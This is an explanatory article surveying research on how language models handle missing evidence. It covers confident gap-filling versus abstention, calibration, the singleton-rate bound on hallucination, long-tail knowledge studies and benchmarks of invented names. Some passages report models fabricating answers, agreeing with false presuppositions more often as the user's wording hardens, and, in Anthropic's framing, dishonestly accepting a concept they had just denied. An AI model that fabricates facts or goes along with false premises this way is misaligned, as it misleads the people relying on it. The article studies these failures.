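# How language models handle gaps and absences in their evidence

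## What counts as a gap, and what a model can do about it

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on one. To answer a factual question, it can draw on what it retained from its training text and on the prompt, which contains the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and the results of any web search the chatbot runs. Sometimes the answer is in neither place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of its lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI whose date of birth appears in few texts. Kalai and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It output "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", in the day-month form they had requested. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

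A gap is a place where the evidence needed for an answer is missing from the training text, the prompt or the surviving record. The three dates are confident gap-filling because each states a specific answer as fact when the available evidence doesn't support one. Gap-filling overlaps with hallucination, the more common term, which usually means a plausible falsehood. But gap-filling need not produce a falsehood, and any of the dates would still have counted if it had happened to be right. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which was a falsehood but not gap-filling, because the word was in the prompt.

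The model could instead have abstained, that is, declined to give a definite answer because the evidence was insufficient, for example by saying "I don't know". It could also have asked which Adam Kalai the user meant, or said that it had no record of the date. A vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but the model would have needed some evidence for that too.

Researchers define abstention differently, so an abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats abstention as a spectrum from flat refusal to partial abstention, such as disclaiming an answer and then offering a tentative one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that does not answer directly, including one that gives caveats or points out which part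 of the question has no answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply that only asks for clarification as an abstention, but if a reply commits to a candidate answer, it grades that answer.

### Why a continuation is always available

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

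p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a date is the most likely continuation, because dates follow "was born on" in text about other people. Nothing in the generation procedure checks whether any text about Kalai supports the particular date. Unlike a database query for a missing row, a language model can't return an empty result. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and it appears only if it is selected over all the possible dates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that language models commonly give every string some positive probability, including false ones. If the probability is spread thinly over many dates, asking three times can easily produce three different ones.

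The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A company article that accompanied the 2025 paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains the difficulty: the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no label to mark a statement as true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so with enough text the errors disappear. Birthdays don't. The article compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with each animal's date of birth, where no algorithm, however advanced, could learn the rule, because there isn't one. (Kalai and his co-authors have a theorem that ties the resulting error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.)

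Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In the typical sequence Kirichenko and colleagues describe, developers fine-tune the model on examples of following instructions, then adjust it to people's preferences, and more recently reward it for answers that a program can verify. A model can learn to decline questions during post-training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes next-word training as an incentive to guess, which later training has to counteract. But post-training can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", then guessing someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

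None of this makes gap-filling inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else, although such a program would be a very poor language model.

### Kinds of gap

Some gaps lie in what the model could have learned. A fact may be rare or unrecorded, like Kalai's birthday. A question may concern something that does not exist, such as a king of Switzerland, so more training text would not supply an answer. An event may also fall after the training cutoff, the date when the developers stopped collecting text. A model whose training text ends in June cannot have learned who won an election in November. This case is awkward because the training text often contains the previous winner's name, which was the correct answer when the text was written.

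The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines where a model's knowledge ends. For a fact k, let Q be the set of question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it in different wordings. The model knows k securely if P(a | q), the probability it gives to the right answer, exceeds some threshold ε for every wording tested. If only some wordings clear the threshold, the model has the knowledge, but its recall depends on the prompt. If none do, the model doesn't know the fact, though people do. If people don't know it either, Q is empty and no model can answer the question. The knowledge boundary, the limit of what a model can reliably recall, is therefore hard to locate from outside. One wrong answer does not establish a gap, because a different wording might have produced the right one.

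Other gaps lie in the prompt. For example, someone might delete a line from meeting minutes and then ask a model what the committee decided. A question can also lack a necessary detail. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner says their dog is prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of prednisone, a steroid, and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Sadi and colleagues made such questions by removing the thing a question was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

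A document can also be complete and still cover only part of its subject. A clinic's list of the vaccinations it has given does not show that a patient never had a tetanus shot somewhere else. Whether a missing entry means "no" depends on the document's coverage, which is the range of cases its compilers set out to record and whether they recorded all of them. Concluding "no" from a missing entry when the source does not fully cover the question is called over-closure.

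The remaining kind of gap comes from what historians and statisticians call survivorship, the distortion that arises because only some records, people or works were preserved. Suppose a landlord's letters survive and his farm labourers left none. A model asked what life was like on the estate may summarise the letters quite accurately and still give a lopsided picture. Survivorship affects both training text and prompts, and there may be no sign of it in the surviving pages.

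A single question can fall under several of these headings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered with a statistical bandwidth, another with an investment fund, and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and all three were wrong. The abbreviation is obscure, so its meaning could be a rare fact, but abbreviations also mean different things in different fields, so the question could equally be missing its context. The paper notes that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context, and either response would have been suitable here.

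Usually, though, the most useful reply depends on the kind of gap. It helps to ask whether further details would make the question answerable, as Kirichenko and colleagues do when sorting their questions. The model should ask for the dog's weight, because knowing it would make that question answerable. No further detail would help with the king of Switzerland, so there the model should correct the premise. Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a reply that points out what is wrong with a question counts as a proper abstention. For the minutes, the most useful reply is probably that the record of the decision seems to be missing. A bare "I don't know" is better than an invented answer in all these cases, but it doesn't tell the dog's owner what to do next.

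### Registering, reporting and acting

Suppose an owner asks what dose to give her dog without stating its weight, and two models both answer 50 mg. In the first model, no part of the computation distinguishes her question from a version that states the weight. In the second, some part does, but the model gives the dose anyway. These are different faults and would need different repairs.

A model registers a gap if its internal state carries information that something is missing. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce the next token. A model reports a gap if it replies that the weight is missing when someone asks whether the question contains everything needed to answer it. It acts on the gap if the missing weight changes its response to the owner's original question, so that it asks for the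 weight or explains how to work out the dose without giving a figure.

Several papers from 2026 distinguish between what a model detects and what it writes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses "representation-behaviour gap" for information that is present inside a model but absent from its output. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) is about models that recognise a question as underspecified but still give a definite answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) separates the internal signal that a mathematical problem has no solution from the signal that the model will say so. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ask which forms of unanswerability share a representation. A model might have a clear internal signal for a missing number in a word problem but none for a missing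 paragraph.

Success at one of these is also limited evidence of success at the others. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would handle every unanswerable question correctly without detecting any gaps. Reports of gaps have a similar weakness, because the question "Is anything missing here?" encourages the model to say yes. A matched case with the evidence in place addresses both problems, such as the same question with the dog's weight stated or the same minutes with the line restored. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, its behaviour is no evidence that it detected the gap.

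### Confidence and calibration

Evidence is often thin without being absent, and then a model can report how sure it is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. In symbols, a model is calibrated if

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

for every level c, so that of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea through a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician Philip Dawid. A minimal demand is that the forecaster's average prediction should match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter demand is that it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of those with an 80% forecast, and so on for every figure.

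A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. One that gave each day of the year a 1-in-365 chance of being Kalai's birthday would be reasonably well calibrated even with no information about Kalai. Calibration can also be easier to achieve than accuracy. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to judge how reliable its answer is.

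Calibration alone does not prevent gap-filling. A model that assigns every date the same probability may still print "15-06", and the reader sees the date without the probability. Confidence governs the answer only if a rule connects the two, such as answering only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold t. The choice of confidence measure also matters. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens differ from the confidence it expresses in words, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats them as partly separate signals that each affect whether the model abstains.

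### Two hypotheses

One view is that models represent absences, meaning that a missing fact or line changes the computation in a way specific to its being missing. Evidence for this would be a signal, internal or in the output, that separates matched cases with and without the gap. The signal must track the gap itself, not a side effect of creating it. Deleting a line also shortens the document, and an invented name is also an unusual string of letters, so a probe could succeed by detecting length or strangeness. Stronger evidence would come from intervention, if altering the signal turned an answer into an abstention or the reverse. A negative result is harder to interpret, since a probe that finds nothing may just be the wrong probe.

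The other view is that models interpolate, filling a gap with whatever would usually be there. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes a version of this, in which a model without sufficient knowledge answers a different question from the one the user intended. Asked about "this chief", it picks a particular chief and answers about him, perhaps correctly. If models interpolate, their errors should look typical. The dose should suit a dog of ordinary size, the decision supplied for a missing one should resemble decisions in other minutes, and the wording should not reveal the substitution. Wrong answers with no tendency toward the typical would count against this view. Kalai's three dates don't settle the question, because the first of January is a common placeholder for an unknown birthday, which looks like interpolation, but the other two could be arbitrary.

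Both hypotheses may hold for the same reply. A model can notice that something is missing only if it expects it to be there, and that expectation is also the best available guide to filling the gap. For example, a model that has learned that minutes record a vote after each motion can use that knowledge to notice that a vote is missing, and also to make one up.

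## Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, "arbitrary". They prove that a base model, which has been through pretraining only, must get some of these facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. The share it must get wrong is roughly the singleton rate, the proportion of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

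### Writing valid text and recognising it

The proof connects generating text with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can use them to classify statements, and a model that rarely generates errors will usually make a good classifier. So if no classifier can reliably judge a certain kind of statement, a model can't reliably generate valid statements of that kind either.

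Kalai and colleagues start from a finite set of plausible texts, which they divide into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p gives no probability to errors. The trained model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

In the classification test, half the items are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items this rule gets wrong, then

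err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cutoff and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept an error because the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The classifier may also reject valid texts because the model gives each of them too little probability. If δ is small, the model must still give the texts below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can receive at most |V|/|E| of this probability, and the rest goes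 to errors.

For example, suppose the model has to name the birthday of a person whose birthday it has never seen. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

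### Estimating what is missing

We can estimate how often the birthdays missing from a training set would come up, even though we can't list them. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. After N samples have been drawn from a distribution, the probability that the next one will be something new is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of items that appeared exactly once, divided by N.

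This works because a sample that is removed and compared with the rest would have been new exactly when it is a singleton. The share of all samples that would have been new is therefore the singleton rate. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, the estimate from a million independent samples is within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with a probability of at least 99%.

It remains to show that a model can only guess at the missing birthdays. Training can't depend on dates that were never in the data, so the proof picks those dates at random after training has finished. If the classifier accepts no date for a person, it misses the true one. If it accepts every date, it also accepts all the wrong ones. Whichever dates it accepts, its expected misclassification rate for that person is 1/2. Doubling this gives an error rate about equal to the missing mass, which the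 singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by N, the number of birthday statements rather than the number of people. Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements. Twenty million people appear once each, perhaps in an obituary, and four million better-known people appear 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people are singletons. The bound subtracts two correction terms from this rate, here 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model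 errs on at least 18% of questions. With only a million statements in the same proportions, the bound would be below 8%.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that comes close to this limit. It memorises every date in the training data and picks a date at random for everyone else. In this example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. It answers correctly about all 20 million singletons and makes errors only about people who were never in the data. The number of singletons only indicates how often questions about such people will arise. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model gets a fact wrong because the fact appeared only once in its training data.

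### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| All training statements are true | More errors are likely, since models also repeat falsehoods from their training text |
| Training examples are independent draws | Copied pages make a fact look repeated, so the singleton rate can understate the missing mass |
| Users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions | The paper calls this unrealistic and expects even more errors without it |
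| Each question has one correct answer, random and unrelated to other answers | A model may infer unseen answers from a pattern, so the bound no longer applies |
| Each answer can be written in only one way | More errors are likely |
| There are many possible wrong answers | For true-or-false questions, the correction term is larger than the singleton rate and the bound is empty |
| The model is calibrated, so δ is small | The bound falls by δ |

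Calibration here is a weak condition because it only compares totals at a single cutoff, and pretraining tends to produce it. Suppose you multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

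A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. It gives that reply a probability of 1, but the reply's probability in the training text, which usually states a date, is far lower. This mismatch makes δ large, which lowers the bound on errors to zero or below.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to stop a model from guessing, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text does. If the text gives a date for 95% of birthday questions and abstains on 5%, the learner described above abstains on 5% of questions about unseen people and guesses on the rest. To abstain on all of them, it has to stop imitating the text, which post-training can teach. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, although current tests reward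 guessing.

### Objections

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They work in the setting of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the argument, which has no prompts and does not treat abstention separately. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If truths are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will very probably also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not solve the problem. A model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining, since one that says only "I don't know" isn't innovating if that sentence is in its training data.

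Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, challenge the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They point out that it leaves almost no room for discovery, because a model would have no reason to prefer an unseen truth to an unseen falsehood. But in chemistry, for instance, known compounds make some untested formulas more plausible than others. They therefore add a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For each unit of probability that a model places on false candidates, it can expect to place between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) on true ones. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model can expect to make one discovery per falsehood.

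Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Models trained on a larger share of these facts made more discoveries. This is a good reason not to treat such facts as simply harmful, but it doesn't help with birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could use. Kalai and Vempala had already limited their claim to arbitrary facts like birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries are neither clearly arbitrary nor clearly systematic.

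*Paper close reading*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 paper's abstract and introduction, questions whether arbitrary facts explain much of the hallucination that people actually see, and asks how the theory handles a model's limited capacity. The body of the paper partly answers this. Its general inequality also covers models that cannot represent a concept well, whatever data they have seen, and Kalai and colleagues use it to discuss invented references. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as the author's web page and other people's bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often made up references. This does not contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but it means that the singleton rate misses an important source of errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

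The same post also reports results from asking newer chatbots for Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. The default DeepSeek model gave a wrong date three times, but answered that it didn't know when the prompt offered that option. These results show how much later training and the wording of the prompt can change the outcome. They are consistent with the theorem, which concerns base models.

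The formula also cannot yet be used to predict a particular model's error rate from the singleton rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the training data in controlled experiments and considered treating an earlier form of the bound as an equation. The fitted weights changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they report only a qualitative relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues regard this work as largely supporting theirs.

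### Rare facts in real models

Before there was a proof, researchers had studied how language models handle the long tail, the large number of facts that are each rarely mentioned. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), introduced PopQA, a set of questions whose subjects range from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

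Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested the long tail on a much larger scale and compared models fact by fact. They drew 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. A language model that was not being tested wrote one question about each fact in Arabic and another in English. They put the questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

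Each model answered every question eight times in each language. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-viewed articles, the share was at least 58% for every model. These shares are somewhat too high because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers. Its estimated error rate was between 4.6% and 13.4%, mostly from such rejections.

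Training data usually includes Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen many of these facts. If so, the singleton bound does not explain why they got them wrong, because it applies even to a model that remembers its training data perfectly. Real models also fail to retain or retrieve some of what they were trained on. Aijaz and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell which facts were absent from it and which the models had not retained. But they found that for 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts gave the correct answer.

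The models hedged at different rates, and the rates also varied by language. For 70.1% of the Arabic facts unknown to Qwen3.6-35B, at least one of its eight answers was a hedge such as "I don't know", compared with 21.4% of the English facts unknown to it. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 51.5% and 5.0%, and for Gemma-4-12B they were 5.5% and 0.1%. When Gemma-4-12B answered without a reasoning step, 90.3% of its answers to the Arabic questions were confident and wrong, and it abstained on 1.1%.

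Increasing model size reduced the share of unknown facts only a little. The share of known Arabic facts was about twice as high for Gemma-4-31B as for Gemma-4-12B (12.9% against 6.5%), but 83.1% of the facts were still unknown for the larger model.

Extra reasoning did not help much either. Having Gemma-4-12B write out its reasoning before answering raised the known share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. On a subset of about 150,000 facts, Aijaz and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high. Its reasoning became about 20 times longer, and the known share in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. Even this gain is probably overstated, because many high-effort attempts ran out of space and the calculation left out the worst-affected questions.

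Both Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B produced about twice as much reasoning for unknown Arabic facts as for known ones. In every model tested with reasoning, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This is partly true by definition, because a fact counts as unknown only if most answers about it are wrong. Reasoning only slightly increased the number of known facts, which is better evidence that it rarely recovers a missing one.

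Finding the unknown facts took much less sampling. When a single sampled answer was wrong, the full eight-answer test also classed the fact as unknown 91–97% of the time. Labelling every fact unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time. Someone with an answer key can use this method to map the gaps in a model's knowledge, for example to choose training examples. A chatbot can't use it to detect its own gaps, because somebody has to know that the sampled answer is wrong. The paper's simulation of a system that proceeds only after a correct trial answer has the same limitation. Wrong answers from Gemma-4-12B fell from 90.3% of Arabic questions to 1.6%, but the simulation used the answer key to decide when to proceed.

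### Whether a second model can help

Aijaz and colleagues compared the models' unknown facts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For two models from different families, such as Llama and Gemma, the unknown sets had a similarity of 0.75–0.91. The known sets overlapped much less, at 0.16–0.61.

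But large sets overlap substantially by chance. If two models each fail on a random 80 of 100 facts, on average they share 64 failures out of the 96 facts that at least one of them misses, a similarity of 0.67. Aijaz and colleagues calculated this baseline for each pair of models and found that the overlap between unknown sets was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap between known sets was 5 to 12 times. The paper's title therefore accurately describes the raw overlap, but relative to chance, the models' known sets overlap more than their unknown sets.

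When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family also lacked it in 76–99% of cases. Consulting a second model will therefore seldom supply an obscure fact that the first one lacks.

Two models that both lack a fact may still give different wrong answers, so they won't necessarily agree. In a hypothetical set of questions, both models answer 10% correctly, only one answers another 10% correctly, and both answer the remaining 80% wrong. If their wrong answers match one time in 365, as with random birthdays, about 98% of the answers they agree on are correct. If both tend to guess the same typical answer, and their wrong answers match one time in five, only about 38% are correct. Aijaz and colleagues did not measure how often the wrong answers matched, though they cite earlier work showing that models' errors are correlated.

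Asking a model the same question twice can reveal some of its errors. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Wrong answers also fell by about two-thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but by only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, but the check misses many errors because the model makes them twice. A second model might catch some of these, but where both models have the same gap, a document that states the fact would be a much better check.

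## Questions about things that do not exist

A researcher who asks a model about an obscure fact needs to know the correct answer, and usually can't find out whether the fact was in the training text. Asking about invented names avoids both problems. Nobody has written about a newly invented festival, so any date a model gives for it is unsupported.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses this idea in a test with 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are terms, which sound like vocabulary from medicine, science or law ("pericline circuit"). The other 25,510 are entities, which sound like particular events, places or works ("Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival").

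### Making a name and scoring the replies

To make a nonexistent term, a program first builds a pool of new words by joining the first part of one existing word to the last part of another. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words in a real term with words from the pool, so "nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry". To make a nonexistent entity, it combines a common phrase with a rarer one. For example, "Methods in" is common in conference names, and adding "Intelligent Human" gives the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

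The program next looks for each name in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.6 trillion tokens. It tries four capitalisation patterns and discards the name if it finds an exact match. Of 109,573 candidates, 31,001 failed this check. Jung and Gonen then dropped some of the remaining entities so that no single pattern would dominate.

A name with no match goes into several questions. For "entermolecule chemistry", these ask whether the term exists, what it means, when it originated and where someone discovered it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. A reply abstains if it expresses enough uncertainty, asks for context, disputes the name or suggests a different one. Every other reply counts as a hallucination:

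hallucination rate = replies that do not abstain / all replies

A model that abstains can still say something false in the same reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims about related things in 11. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a supposed collision at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

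### Results

Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all the names. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed, 22.0% for dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for what the name meant. The rate varied far more between models than between questions. Over all four questions, it was 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B.

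Other models answered questions about a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives some of their hallucination rates, with Llama 3.1-8B for comparison.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3-14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
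| Qwen 3-32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 15.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Larger models were not always better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3-70B also did worse than Llama 3.1-8B on most questions, but these models differ in version as well as size. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of the 70B model on a different set of invented names. Llama 3.1-70B treated 24.0% of the invented things as real, and Llama 3.3-70B treated 40.8% as real. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1-405B, had the lowest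 rate, at 6.9%. The gap between the two Llama models in the table may therefore be due more to training than to size.

The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, seldom said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but they explained what it was more than half the time. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium lowered the rate at which it explained the meaning of invented terms from 54.8% to 41.0%, though this improvement may partly reflect which questions it finished. The rates cover only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer. It finished only 25% of its replies to questions about where a term came from.

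Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B did better than the general model Gemma 3-4B (a rate of 47.2% against 90.1%), but BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model (76.0% against 66.8%). SaulLM-7B also did worse than Mistral on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

### What the question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "Who is the king of France now?", an example from *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), presupposes that France has a king. "When did Methods in Intelligent Human take place?" presupposes that there was such a conference. Naming a year accepts that it existed, and so does replying that the date is unknown. A model can reject the presupposition only by raising something the user didn't ask about, whereas it can answer "Does it exist?" with a plain "no".

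This probably explains part of the difference between the columns of the table, but the questions differ in other ways. Llama 3.1-8B wrongly confirmed that things existed in 10.0% of replies on the full benchmark, yet it supplied a date in only 1.4% and a place in 4.0%. Questions about dates also presuppose that the thing exists, so presupposition can't be the only cause. Jung and Gonen suggest that the form of the answer matters, since many sentences could plausibly explain a term, while a date has to be specific. They found that questions about a term's origin, uses and related concepts also led to more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

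A cleaner test keeps the claim the same and changes only how strongly the user assumes it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this with about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared in a neutral question, one that hinted at belief and one that assumed there was evidence for it. Of the two strongest versions, one asked for an article supporting the claim and the other demanded an article with citations.

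Models agreed with false claims more often as the wording became stronger. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Even with reasoning, models failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims on average, and 37–70% when the wording was strongest. In some cases the models may have agreed because they were following instructions, since a user who demands a supporting article has asked for a one-sided text. But when Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim, they found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them.

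Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test in which the model is asked first whether a made-up concept exists, then how people usually apply it. The model gets credit only if it rejects the concept both times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, followed by Mythos 5. The test is harder than the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the earlier test had become too easy to distinguish between models.

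Anthropic calls it dishonest for a model to deny that a concept exists when asked directly and then go along with a question that assumes it does, because the model accepts something it knows to be false. Without matched questions about real concepts, the two answers can't show that the model knows this, because it might answer "no" to any odd-looking name.

### Recognition or caution

Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts, both common ones, with at least 500 matches in Dolma, and rare ones, with at most 15. Most models abstained far more on invented names than on common concepts, which a uniformly cautious model would not do. But the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 3-8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so some of their success came from general caution.

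Models' abstention on invented names resembled their abstention on rare concepts much more than on common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare concepts and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. If caution alone explained the abstentions, the two correlations should be similar. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. For common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said it had no particular date or place.

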